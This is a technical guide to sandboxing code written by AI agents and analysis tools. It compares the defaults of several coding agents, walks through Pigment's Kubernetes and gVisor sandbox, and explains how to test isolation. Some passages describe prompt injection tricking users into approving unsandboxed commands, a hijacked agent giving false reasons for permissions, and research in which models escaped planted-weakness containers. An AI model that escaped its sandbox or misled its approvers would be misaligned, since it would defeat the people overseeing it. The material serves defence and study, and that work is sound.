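| Reading files | Allowed almost anywhere the user can read | Compilers and other build tools need files from outside the project | Keys and passwords elsewhere on the machine may be readable |
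| Using the network | Off | Commands can't upload what they have read | Commands can't download packages |

The two protected folders are exceptions because changes there could weaken the sandbox. The `.codex` folder holds the agent's settings. The `.git` folder can hold hooks, which are small programs that the version-control software git runs automatically, often outside the sandbox. Protecting these folders only partly solves the problem. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a code-formatting package inside the project, and the user's editor then runs that package whenever the user saves a file.

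The defaults for reading and networking depend on each other. A hostile script may be able to read a key stored elsewhere on the laptop, but it can't send the key anywhere while the network is off. If the user turns on full network access to install a package, that protection disappears. Before installing the package, the user should block access to the files that hold keys, which OpenAI lets them do for individual files or groups of files, and allow network access only to the site that supplies the package.

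OpenAI sets stricter rules for its own staff, according to its account of its internal setup. Staff must run Codex inside the sandbox, where it can contact expected sites without approval. OpenAI blocks some other sites outright and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

The developer of an analysis tool can put only the table and a known set of packages in the sandbox, so the tool doesn't need read access as broad as Codex's.

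### Zed and Claude Code

By October 2026, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, points out. For users of these tools, the default settings now matter more than whether a sandbox exists. Zed and Claude Code have similar limits but different defaults:

| | Zed | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the sandbox | On for everyone since release 1.14 | The user or an administrator turns it on |
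| Writing files | Project folders, except `.git` | The current working folder |
| Reading files | Not among the default restrictions | Almost the whole computer, including common credential files |
| Network | Blocked until the user grants access | Blocked until the user approves each new site |
| When a command needs more | The agent requests a specific permission for a limited time and gives a reason | The user can approve a site, or let the command run outside the sandbox |
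| What the sandbox covers | The agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages | Terminal commands and any programs they start |

The details for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Auto mode is separate from the sandbox, so Anthropic's August change to the default gave users a reviewer but did not turn on the sandbox.

Zed's sandbox is on by default, so it protects even people who have never thought about sandboxing. Claude Code's protects only users who know about it and turn it on. However, Zed's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's editing tool, agents from other companies, or Windows shells that don't use Windows Subsystem for Linux.

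### Rules for defaults and exceptions

**The sandbox should be on by default.** Many people in Prasakis's survey had never considered a sandbox, so only a default would protect them. A default also lets the tool's maker test the limits against common tasks once, instead of leaving every user to find and configure an optional sandbox.

**Tools shouldn't silently fall back to running commands unsandboxed.** If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, because a package is missing or the operating system doesn't support it, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands unsandboxed. Someone who asked for isolation may miss the warning and continue without it. In GitHub's Copilot app, by contrast, the sandbox is off by default, but once a user has turned it on, commands fail with an error if the operating system can't enforce the limits (GitHub, 2026).

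Companies can make Claude Code equally strict through settings that an administrator controls:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting stops Claude Code from starting without a working sandbox. The third prevents the agent from retrying a blocked command outside it. Developers can still add to a list of commands that always run outside the sandbox, and the administrator can't lock that list.

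An application can refuse to run code and still be usable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside its virtual machine, so nothing worked if the machine failed to start. It then moved the part that handles the conversation with the user outside and kept the generated code inside. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still explain the problem and help fix it.

**Exceptions should be narrow and temporary.** An exception should open only what the task needs, because an attacker who controls a later script could use any extra access. If a program has to write to a second folder, the user can add that folder to the list and keep every other limit. Claude Code also lets the agent ask to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox. This is convenient, but Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can allow a command to run unsandboxed.

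When a sandbox doesn't offer a narrow exception, people use a broad one. The software company makandra wanted Claude Code to run tests that connect to a local database. These connections use sockets, which let programs on the same machine exchange data, but the sandbox could not allow access to only the socket the tests needed. makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox* therefore tells developers to allow access to all sockets. This is risky because some sockets connect to powerful services, including one that controls Docker and can give a script access to the host. The company accepts the risk because Claude Code would otherwise have to skip the tests or run unsandboxed more often. A setting for individual sockets would have let the tests run without this risk.

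Claude Code gained another partial exception in July 2026, a setting that removes the sandbox's file limits but keeps its network limits. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026) lists it as `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`. kai_kou's *Claude Code v2.1.216で「書き込みは自由・通信だけ制限」が可能になった* explains that tools that manage servers often need to write outside the working folder, which the sandbox blocks, and that turning off the whole sandbox also removes the network limits. The new setting is better than no sandbox, but Anthropic warned in 2025 that the two kinds of limit depend on each other. A script that can change any file may be able to alter the system and regain network access. Allowing writes to only the extra folder the tool needs is safer.

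Temporary exceptions matter because people rarely remember to remove a permission after the task ends. Zed's agent can ask for extra access for a limited time, and the user sees which access it wants and the reason it gives. That reason can help the user decide, but a hijacked agent could give a convincing false one, so Zed never lets the agent ask for write access to `.git`.

The exception also has to apply to exactly what the user approved. Zed's developers describe a flaw in which a folder's name could come to refer to a different folder between the user's approval and the sandbox starting. The agent would then have been able to write to files the user had never agreed to share. The gap usually lasted a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker could keep trying. Zed now detects the change and refuses to run the command.

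**Risky settings should have names that make clear what protection the user will lose.** Claude Code's `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` is clear enough that a colleague who finds it in a log will understand what happened. Other names in the same product are easier to confuse. "Auto-allow mode" approves commands because the sandbox contains them, while "auto mode" relies on a model to judge them and works with or without a sandbox. A user who mixes them up could believe that a sandbox is in place when only a model is reviewing the commands.

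Users need to see whether code is running in a sandbox, because people grant permissions more readily when they think one is protecting them. When a coding agent on GitLab's software-development platform ran without a sandbox, GitLab put a warning in the job log. The agent's task could still finish normally, so developers had little reason to read the log. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail if there is no sandbox.

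The display should show the limits in force, not the ones the user selected. In GitHub's Copilot app, the project settings show what the app will request, but a company's policy can make the real limits stricter. A short message beside the agent's output, such as "Sandbox on, network off", would be more informative than a switch on a settings page and would help explain why a download failed.

### Whether strict defaults make people switch everything off

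A strict default could make users less safe if it annoys them into turning off all protection. Anthropic's usage data shows that this is a serious concern. According to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese-language report on the data by 华尔街见闻, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode, even though its name, `bypassPermissions`, makes the risk clear.

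Almost half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules to approve certain commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run. A Python program can do nearly anything the user can, so these rules are almost as broad as a general permission, even though they look narrower.

These users were avoiding prompts, but not necessarily sandbox limits. The data is a strong reason to prompt users less often, which a sandbox makes possible, but it doesn't show that people reject limits they seldom notice. It also doesn't show how many people in bypass mode were already working inside a container, where skipping the prompts can be reasonable.

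The objection is stronger when the limits stop ordinary work. makandra loosened its sandbox because the tests failed, and most former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey had decided theirs wasn't worth the effort. OpenAI accepted broad read access in Codex to avoid blocking ordinary work.

In early tests of Cursor's sandbox, the agent kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. The developers rewrote the error messages to name the limit responsible and, in some cases, to suggest requesting permission. Agents then recovered from blocked commands much better, and performance on the company's internal tests improved significantly. The company also introduced the sandbox gradually and collected feedback before releasing it fully. In February 2026, a third of requests on supported systems ran inside it. Haugland doesn't report how many of the other users had turned it off.

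A default should therefore be strict about things that ordinary work rarely needs and more permissive about the rest. If many users ask for the same exception, the tool's maker should consider adding it to the default in its narrowest form. Makers could test this approach by randomly assigning users one of two defaults and comparing how many turn the sandbox off completely. The companies' figures for prompts and stops don't show this.

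### What carries over to analysis tools

All of these figures come from coding agents, whose users can usually read at least some of the code, but a sales manager often can't. Showing such a manager 40 lines of pandas and asking for approval makes them responsible for a risk they have no way to judge. They will probably approve, because refusing means getting no answer.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Cowork, whose users mostly do office work. The company argues that if judging an exception takes expertise that a typical user doesn't have, an administrator should set an always-on boundary with no exceptions. Some analyses also run when nobody is present to answer a prompt, such as a sales report that the tool produces every morning. Anthropic says of coding agents that work unattended that "the limits have to be built into the system itself" (quoted in Help Net Security's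 *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, 2026).

The rules still apply, but most of them become the developer's responsibility:

| Rule | In an analysis tool |
|---|---|
| On by default | The framework runs generated code in a sandbox unless the developer changes a setting. The manager has no switch. |
| No silent fallback | If the sandbox is unavailable, the tool doesn't run the script. It tells the manager that it can't calculate the answer now and alerts the developer. |
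| Narrow, temporary exceptions | The developer reviews requests for new data or packages and adds a limited function, such as the one for exchange rates. |
| Plain names | The developer's settings include names such as `run_on_host_without_sandbox`. |
| Visible mode | The developer's monitoring shows which sandbox ran each script. The manager sees which files and outside data the answer used. |

The manager should still make some decisions, because they concern the business and not the code. The manager can answer "Replace the region names in 12 tables?" or "Send these 300 customer addresses to the mapping service?" without knowing Python. The tool, not the model, should write these questions, using the files and network addresses that the sandbox recorded, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe the action misleadingly.

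Some evidence suggests that people consider this kind of question more carefully. ITmedia reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw a danger, but they were clearly willing to refuse when asked about the work they wanted done. An analysis tool should prompt the manager only for decisions of that kind, and the sandbox should enforce the answer. If the manager refuses to send the addresses, the script should have no connection to the mapping service.

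## A worked case: from prototype to production

Many of the finance staff who use Pigment's planning software are probably no more qualified than the sales manager to approve a Python script. The company's Analyst Agent explains figures such as the gap between planned and actual revenue. *Fully ramped* (Hood, 2025) gives the example of a finance chief preparing for an earnings call, when leaked results could do serious harm.

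An earlier version of the assistant relied on fixed tools. Arsenyev (2024), in *Agentic AI for data analysis in Pigment*, describes a model that could, for instance, call a tool to break a total down by region or quarter. The model received only the data it requested. This limited what it could do wrong, but each new kind of calculation needed a new tool. Blondel, Busser and Loisel, in *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution*, explained in June 2026 how the company moved to generated code.

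The sandbox had to run Python, accept data, add little delay, and work both in Docker on developers' machines and in Kubernetes in production. Pigment's team also wanted to avoid a new supplier, because they would first have had to check its price, security and compliance. This made hosted services such as E2B less attractive, but meant Pigment had to do more of the engineering itself.

### The prototype

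The team didn't yet know whether generated code would be useful, so it tested the idea with as little effort as possible. It chose llm-sandbox, an open-source library that starts a container, installs packages, runs a script and returns the output. The library worked with both Docker and Kubernetes and passed Pigment's security review for outside software.

The prototype allowed two packages, pandas and NumPy. It also checked each script against a list of text patterns, such as one that matches any import statement. If a script matched, the application sent the model the reason so that the model could write another script.

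These checks are only advisory. *llm-sandbox 0.3.46* (Huynh, 2026) warns that the library will run a script its policy has flagged unless the developer's code checks the result and acts on it. Yet LLM Sandbox's *Security Guide* describes a setting that "will block" code above a chosen severity. A developer who sets a policy but forgets the extra call could easily believe the policy is working.

The ban on imports was awkward because the scripts needed pandas. The application therefore checked the model's script first, then added the imports and a line to load the data. For the sales question, the combined script would look roughly like this:

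```python
import numpy as np                  # the application adds these three lines
import pandas as pd                 # after checking the model's script
df1 = pd.read_csv("df1.csv")

totals = df1.pivot_table(index="region", columns="quarter",
                         values="revenue", aggfunc="sum")
print((totals["Q4"] - totals["Q3"]).sort_values().head(1))
```

The model kept writing import lines no matter how the team worded its instructions. The library could check a script only after starting a container, so every unnecessary import wasted one. The team fixed this by checking for imports before starting the container. Automatically deleting harmless lines such as `import pandas` could also have avoided the need for the model to rewrite the script.

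All of this ran on Pigment's staging platform, an isolated test environment that resembles production. The platform held no production data, and only employees could use it. A script that got past the checks might have broken the test environment, but it couldn't have read a customer's accounts.

### Why the checks were inadequate for production

In production, any customer might steer the model towards harmful code, and Blondel and colleagues concluded that pattern checks could not be the security boundary. The checks had the same kind of gap that NVIDIA's red team found in PandasAI. Pandas, which Blondel's team couldn't ban, itself imports a module that can run other programs. The team still considered the checks useful for rejecting obviously unsuitable code early.

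### A few weeks to release

The prototype was so successful that the agent's next release would not have been viable without code execution. The team had a few weeks to make it safe for customers. They considered replacing llm-sandbox with other forms of virtualisation or with outside hosting, including sandboxes from model providers, but decided that none gave them enough control.

To meet the deadline, the team ranked its security requirements by weighing the risk each one addressed against the work it required. It addressed straightforward risks first and left defenses against the most complex exploits until last, because it considered those exploits a smaller part of the attack surface.

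Blondel and colleagues don't give the full order, but two of the restrictions show the reasoning behind it. Blocking network access stops even a simple script from sending a customer's figures to an outside address. gVisor, which keeps most system calls away from the host's kernel, mainly helps against an attacker who has a working kernel exploit.

The finished sandbox has 12 restrictions:

| Restriction | What it helps prevent |
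|---|---|
| Dedicated machines for generated code | An escaped script reaching Pigment's other software on the same machine |
| A separate Kubernetes namespace (a division of the cluster) | Generated code sharing settings and permissions with other software |
| A new sandbox for each execution, with temporary files held in memory | A script reading what an earlier one left behind |
| No communication between sandboxes | A script attacking another customer's running analysis |
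| No internal network or internet access | Sending data out or contacting Pigment's other services |
| Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard | Common ways of gaining administrator rights |
| Limits on memory and processor time | One script slowing down everyone else's |
| A read-only main file system | Changes to Python or other installed software |
| No credentials in the sandbox | Theft of passwords and keys |
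| No permissions for the sandbox itself | Generated code controlling other parts of the cluster |
| A minimal image | Use of command shells and other tools that the analysis doesn't need |
| gVisor | Attacks on the host's kernel |

Several of these protections overlap, which helps if one fails. An attacker who escaped gVisor would reach a machine reserved for generated code, but other customers' analyses might be running there.

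### A faster start

The prototype created a new pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, for every execution. If no existing machine had room, adding a new one took more than 30 seconds. Fetching the container image took another 8 to 12 seconds if the machine didn't already have it.

For the production release, Pigment kept placeholder pods running. Each used the same image as a real sandbox and reserved the same resources, but had a lower priority. When a script arrived:

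1. Kubernetes removed a placeholder to make room, which took a few milliseconds.
2. The real sandbox started in that space.
3. Kubernetes created another placeholder in the background, so the customer didn't have to wait for a new machine.
4. When the script finished, Pigment destroyed its sandbox.

Another program fetched the image onto each new machine and then labelled the machine as ready. Sandboxes could start only on labelled machines. With both measures, a new sandbox took 1 to 2 seconds to start on average.

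This is faster without weakening isolation, because no customer's code runs in a placeholder. The pool built into llm-sandbox instead reuses containers in later sessions, and Huynh's sample settings allow up to 100 uses of each. A service shouldn't share such a pool between customers.

Kubernetes' *Overprovision Node Capacity For A Cluster* documents the placeholder method, but developers need to adapt its sample settings to their cloud provider. The sample gives placeholders a priority of −1,000. By default, Google's Kubernetes service doesn't add machines for pods with a priority below −10, according to Google Cloud's *Provision extra compute capacity for rapid Pod scaling*. If a developer copied the sample there, the reserve could stop refilling once the existing machines were full.

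### Larger tables

The first production version could analyse only a few thousand rows. To the team's surprise, this was enough for most uses, but some customers had hundreds of thousands of rows. Pigment changed its data service to save large tables in Google's cloud storage, and then had to get them into a sandbox with no network access.

The team chose the simplest method. The tool that runs the scripts already had the storage keys, so it downloads the table and pushes it into the sandbox. Giving the script internet access and the keys would have broken the isolation, and a proxy would have been another service to build and run.

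The team worried that moving the data twice would be slow, so it measured the delay. A table with 990,000 rows and two columns took less than a second to download and push into the sandbox, only 0.02 seconds longer than one with 500,000 rows. For a table of 1,000 rows, the new step added about half a second to an analysis of around 25 seconds. Most of the delay therefore doesn't depend on the number of rows. A table with many columns would take longer, but the team didn't report testing one.

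### What the customer waits for and what Pigment pays

The table below assumes that the 25 seconds include one sandbox start with a placeholder available. The last two rows add the measured delays to that total.

| Step | Time | Whole analysis | Share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data | 0.5 s | 25 s | 2% |
| Starting a sandbox with a placeholder available | 1–2 s | 25 s | 4–8% |
| Fetching the image | 8–12 s | 33–37 s | 24–32% |
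| Adding a machine and fetching the image | At least 38–42 s | At least 63–67 s | At least 60–63% |

Moving data faster would save the customer at most half a second, while running out of capacity could more than double the wait. If the agent runs several scripts to answer a question, it needs a new sandbox for each, and starting the sandboxes for three scripts would take 3 to 6 seconds.

Blondel and colleagues call cost the main drawback of placeholders, but they don't give the number, size or price. Google's prices allow a rough estimate, since Pigment (2025) announced that it would use Google Cloud's infrastructure. Google Cloud's *Committed use discounts* gives prices in Iowa of $0.0445 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0049225 for each gigabyte of memory, on a plan that charges by pod. A placeholder with one processor and two gigabytes would cost:

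```
(1 × $0.0445 + 2 × $0.0049225) × 730 hours = $39.67 a month
```

Twenty placeholders would cost about $793 a month and would let 20 extra sandboxes start during the roughly 40 seconds it takes to prepare another machine. At 20,000 analyses a month, they would add about four cents to the cost of each analysis.

Pigment first guessed the number of placeholders from the expected number of users and added a wide margin. It then monitored start times and free capacity and adjusted the number to match actual use.

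A team starting now could keep fewer placeholders running. *Introducing the GKE standby buffer* (Yablonka and Kurdej, 2026) describes a reserve of suspended machines that take about 30 seconds to resume and incur charges only for storage and a network address. A small running reserve can serve the first customers in a rush while the suspended machines resume. In Google's own tests, sandboxes were given space in under a second, at up to 90% less than the cost of keeping full capacity running. The ready-made warm pool described in Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* could also replace some of what Pigment built by hand.

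### Which compromises were safe

Weak checks were acceptable in the prototype because the test environment contained no customer data. The row limit was also a safe shortcut, since it made the first version less useful to some customers without exposing anyone's data.

Leaving complex exploits until last was riskier. On 29 April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* calls it the worst Linux vulnerability in years and says that Kubernetes' restricted standard doesn't block it. The security company Bugcrowd lists gVisor as unaffected. A sandbox with Pigment's other 11 restrictions but no gVisor could therefore have been vulnerable. The safety of this choice depended on when Pigment released the feature, and Blondel and colleagues don't say whether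 gVisor was in place by then.

Kernel exploits have also become cheaper to produce. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI's agents built working exploits for 948 flaws at about $1,280 each. OpenAI has not released the model they used, and some of the flaws may be unreachable from inside a container. Even so, a team with the same deadline today should postpone features, as Pigment did with large tables, rather than release without gVisor or a microVM.

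Pigment was also fortunate that its tests went well, because it began the main security work only after the prototype had made code execution essential to the release. If pandas had failed under gVisor, the company would have had to delay the release, find another strong boundary, or accept a weaker one.

Blondel and colleagues call the result "fully isolated", but they report no outside test or attempt to break out of it. Their average start time doesn't show customers' longest waits, and they don't report how many analyses failed because of the restrictions. One successful project can't show whether building a sandbox was better than buying one. Pigment already used Kubernetes, and the three authors include a site reliability engineer and a security engineer. A company without those skills may get a safer sandbox sooner by spending a few weeks checking a new supplier.

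## Checking that the sandbox holds and gets used

A team would have to test both security and usability to fill the gaps in Pigment's account, because developers might abandon a secure sandbox that is too awkward to use, or favor one because it blocks very little.

Neither kind of test can replace the other. A security test runs inside the sandbox, so it can't detect scripts that the application ran elsewhere, and a usability test can't detect a sandbox that allows too much.

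### What SandboxEval checks

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) present 51 security tests, handwritten in Python, for environments that run untrusted code. They had also asked a code-writing model to generate some tests, but most of its output needed repairs before it would run.

Each test attempts or imitates one thing a hostile script might do. The team directly ran the tests that only read information. For changes to files, it checked the script's permissions and inferred what the script could have changed. For network attacks and destructive actions, it used harmless stand-ins, such as writing random data to folders to see whether a script might be able to fill the disk.

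The team tried the tests on Dyff, a platform its own institute develops for evaluating AI systems. Dyff's isolation resembles Pigment's, with gVisor, Kubernetes' restricted standard, limits on computing resources and almost no network access.

| What the tests try to do | Number of tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system | 10 | Seven succeeded, including reading environment variables; Dyff blocked access to sensors, other users and other processes |
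| Explore folders | 6 | Succeeded |
| Read files' owners, permissions and other details | 3 | Succeeded |
| Change files, their contents or their permissions | 17 | Scripts could write only in two system folders, and could not change owners or permissions there |
| Contact the outside world | 8 | Blocked |
| Take over, overload or shut down the system | 7 | Blocked |

The environment variables were the most useful finding because they included keys. Dyff's network block would have stopped a script from sending the keys out directly, but in an analysis tool a script could still print them. Because of these results, the team reviewed whether the container needed those variables.

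Many of the other successes were harmless, such as reading the time zone, so the number of successes doesn't measure how secure the sandbox is. Before running the tests, a developer should write down the expected result of each one. In the sales tool, a script should be able to read `sales.csv` but not a key or another customer's upload.

Rabin and colleagues also ran the tests for outside communication and shutdown on a research laptop without a sandbox, where the tests succeeded. Developers should make the same comparison, using a disposable machine. A test that also fails without a sandbox may be broken, in which case its failure inside the sandbox does not show that the sandbox blocked anything.

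### What a pass doesn't prove

None of the 51 tests includes an attempt to exploit a flaw in gVisor or the host's kernel. Most would probably give the same results in an ordinary container with the same settings, even though its boundary is weaker. The stand-ins add some uncertainty, because a script that has permission to do something might still fail to do it.

The tests also run in one session, so they don't show whether one customer can read another's data. Rabin and colleagues cite earlier research on OpenAI's GPT platform in which files uploaded in one session were accessible from another. A developer can test for this by saving a harmless marked file in one customer's session and looking for it from another customer's session.

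Later evaluations deal with some of these gaps. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded unclear results as "inconclusive" rather than as passes. Some of their checks were still misleading. An early one suggested that Arrakis lacked a Linux safeguard because it examined only the program's main thread, but 32 of the other threads had the safeguard. A check for leaked disk information on Daytona passed in one run only because earlier sandboxes had left a virtual disk attached to the host, and it failed in the next run.

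A passing test result can also go out of date without any change to the sandbox. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked in May 2026, Arrakis had used the same version of its virtual machine monitor for at least 471 days and had missed 12 releases, including fixes for two serious flaws. The self-hosted version of E2B had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days and had lacked a fix for one serious flaw for at least 44 days. The researchers couldn't tell which version E2B's hosted service used, so its customers would have to ask E2B.

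Developers should therefore check software versions regularly and repeat security tests after each update. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that deploy software, runs live isolation checks on every release. Its documentation also states that the configuration is meant to stop accidental and opportunistic access, not a hostile model that attacks the kernel. Stating this limit helps prevent people from assuming that a pass shows more protection than it does.

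The largest change is that a language model can now do the testing. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 tasks, each involving a container setup in which they had planted a known weakness. They put each setup inside a virtual machine so that a model that escaped the container would still be contained. The first models they tested never solved the hardest tasks. Within two months of publication, they found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could solve each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It could process 40 times as much text per attempt as the earlier models, which may account for some of the improvement.

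Every container in these experiments had a weakness and nobody was monitoring it, so the results don't show how often models would escape from a well-maintained service. They also don't cover gVisor or microVMs. But models also found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended, so a fixed list of tests is no longer enough for a service with many customers' data. A company can have a capable model attack a copy of its service that contains no real data or keys. If the model fails, a weakness may still exist, because Marchand and colleagues found that success rates generally rose when models could work for longer.

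### SideKernel's 23 capability tests

Prasakis compared the features of five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, including SideKernel. The 23 tests cover the most common difficulties from the survey of coding-agent users: sharing files, networking and setup. They check, for instance, whether a 10-gigabyte file arrives intact, whether the user can allow only chosen websites, and whether installed packages survive a restart. A sandbox passes a test if it has a documented, built-in way to do the task.

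| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The two leaders, Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, each passed 16 of the tests, but they have different strengths. Only Docker Sandboxes could restrict traffic to an allowlist, show which sites the sandbox had contacted, and store users' own secrets. Only SideKernel could paste images into a Claude session, copy text out of one, and reuse the Claude login from the Mac. The total weights every test equally, but the developer of an analysis tool would probably care much more about Docker's three features.

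Prasakis developed SideKernel and carried out the evaluation. To reduce bias, Prasakis fixed the criteria for passing before each round and published them. But the same survey guided both SideKernel's design and the choice of tests, which gives SideKernel an advantage.

Scoring still required judgement. To pass one file-sharing test, a sandbox must let the user bring in a file without typing a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM all need such a command, but Prasakis marked them as passing. Under the written rule, Docker Sandboxes' score would drop to 18 and the other two scores to 11, leaving SideKernel alone in first place.

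A product can also have a feature that is hard to use. Prasakis recorded ease of use separately, in notes that describe a task as having "friction" if it takes at least three extra actions. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel both earn one point for letting the user bring in an outside file. In Docker Sandboxes, the user has to open another terminal, remember the sandbox's name, find the right folder and type the command. In SideKernel, the user can drag the file into the Claude session and approve the transfer.

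A sixth sandbox, VibeBox, met the inclusion criteria, but Prasakis couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs. It therefore has no score, even though failing to start is among the most serious usability problems.

Watching people use a sandbox can reveal problems that a list of features would miss. In the Seccomp trial, Alhindi and Hallett found that two of the six working sandboxes blocked a system call that the program needed to exit after an error. Both developers had focused on what the program did when it ran without errors. The team behind an analysis tool could ask a few developers who are new to it to add a package and to diagnose a failing script, such as one with a misspelt column name, and time each task.

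### An acceptance checklist for an analysis tool

Tests before release can't show what happens once customers use the tool, so the team also needs measurements from real use. The warning signs below are suggestions for a shared service, and each team should adjust the numerical limits to suit its users.

| Item | Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Runs inside the sandbox | Scripts in the sandboxes' logs, divided by all generated scripts the application ran | Less than 100% |
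| Fallback rate | Runs that used a different boundary from the intended one, divided by all runs | Any run with a weaker boundary |
| Slowest 5% of startups | The time within which 95% of sandboxes start | More than 3 seconds |
| Task success inside and outside | Success rates for the same scripts with and without the sandbox | A gap of more than 1 percentage point |
| Legitimate requests refused | Runs in which the sandbox refused something the task needed, divided by all runs | More than 1%, or repeated refusals of the same request |
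| Exceptions never withdrawn | Exceptions still in force after their end date | Any |

The first two items measure different things. *EffGen* (2026) describes an agent framework that normally runs code in Docker but automatically switches to a lighter sandbox if Docker is unavailable. All of its runs could be sandboxed even if many used the lighter sandbox, so the log has to record which kind ran each script. The coding benchmark *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) is stricter. If isolation is unavailable, it records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected.

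The log should also record which boundary was in place. For gVisor, the application can check this by reading the kernel version inside the sandbox before it runs the script. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, gVisor reported its own kernel version, while Daytona's container reported the host's.

To compare task success inside and outside the sandbox, the team should replay saved scripts, because a model may write a different script each time it answers a question. *TideSand* (2026) uses this method to evaluate a system that fits more agent sandboxes onto a server. It replays the same recorded sessions under the new system and under strict resource limits, then compares the task scores. For an analysis tool, the runs outside the sandbox should use a disposable machine and invented data.

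The comparison should use the same memory and processor limits that customers get. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-percentage-point gap on one set of coding tasks between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. A sandbox with too little memory could therefore make the model appear worse at analysis.

Customer complaints are a poor measure of how often the sandbox wrongly refuses requests. If the sandbox blocks a package and the model rewrites the script without it, the customer notices only that the answer took longer. Someone on the team has to read a sample of the refusals in the log and judge which requests should have been allowed.

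### Tracing a fault in a service that looks healthy

This example and its numbers are invented. A company runs its sales-analysis tool on ten servers that share the work equally. The tool runs 20,000 scripts in a 30-day month, and every script is supposed to run in gVisor. The average startup takes one second, and no customer complains.

| Item | Result for the month | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs inside the sandbox | 20,000 of 20,000 (100%) | Pass |
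| Fallback rate | 400 of 20,000 (2%) ran in an ordinary container | **Fail** |
| Slowest 5% of startups | 95% started within 2.1 seconds | Pass |
| Task success inside and outside | 962 of 1,000 inside; 965 of 1,000 outside | Pass |
| Legitimate requests refused | 60 of 20,000 (0.3%) | Pass |
| Exceptions never withdrawn | 0 of 4 past their end date | Pass |

The application's own log lists gVisor for all 20,000 runs because it records what the application requested. The kernel check reveals the 400 fallbacks. The team first groups them by customer and by package but finds no pattern. Then it groups them by server and date:

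| Group | Runs in an ordinary container |
|---|---|
| The other nine servers, all month | 0 of 18,000 |
| Server 7, days 1 to 24 | 0 of 1,600 |
| Server 7, days 25 to 30 | 400 of 400 |

Every script on server 7 has run on the host's kernel since day 25. The maintenance records show that an engineer reinstalled the server the night before. The team stops sending work to it and examines its settings, where the name "gVisor" now points to runc, the program that starts ordinary containers. The engineer explains that gVisor had failed to install, and that using runc was meant to be a temporary way to get the server running again. Nobody added the change to the list of exceptions, so the checklist item for exceptions still passed.

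The other measurements did not reveal the problem. Ordinary containers run the same scripts, and on server 7 they started slightly faster than gVisor had. A security test on one randomly chosen server would have missed the fault nine times out of ten. Even on server 7, most of SandboxEval's tests would probably have given the expected results, although a careful reader might have noticed the kernel version in one test's output.

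The team can't assume the 400 scripts were harmless. It reviews the saved scripts and server 7's logs for signs of an escape, wipes the server, and replaces any keys stored there. It then reinstalls gVisor and changes the application so that it won't run a script if the kernel check fails. To test this change, the team applies the same wrong setting to a spare server and confirms that the application won't run anything there. If gVisor fails to install again, the server will produce errors from its first script, and the team will know the same day.
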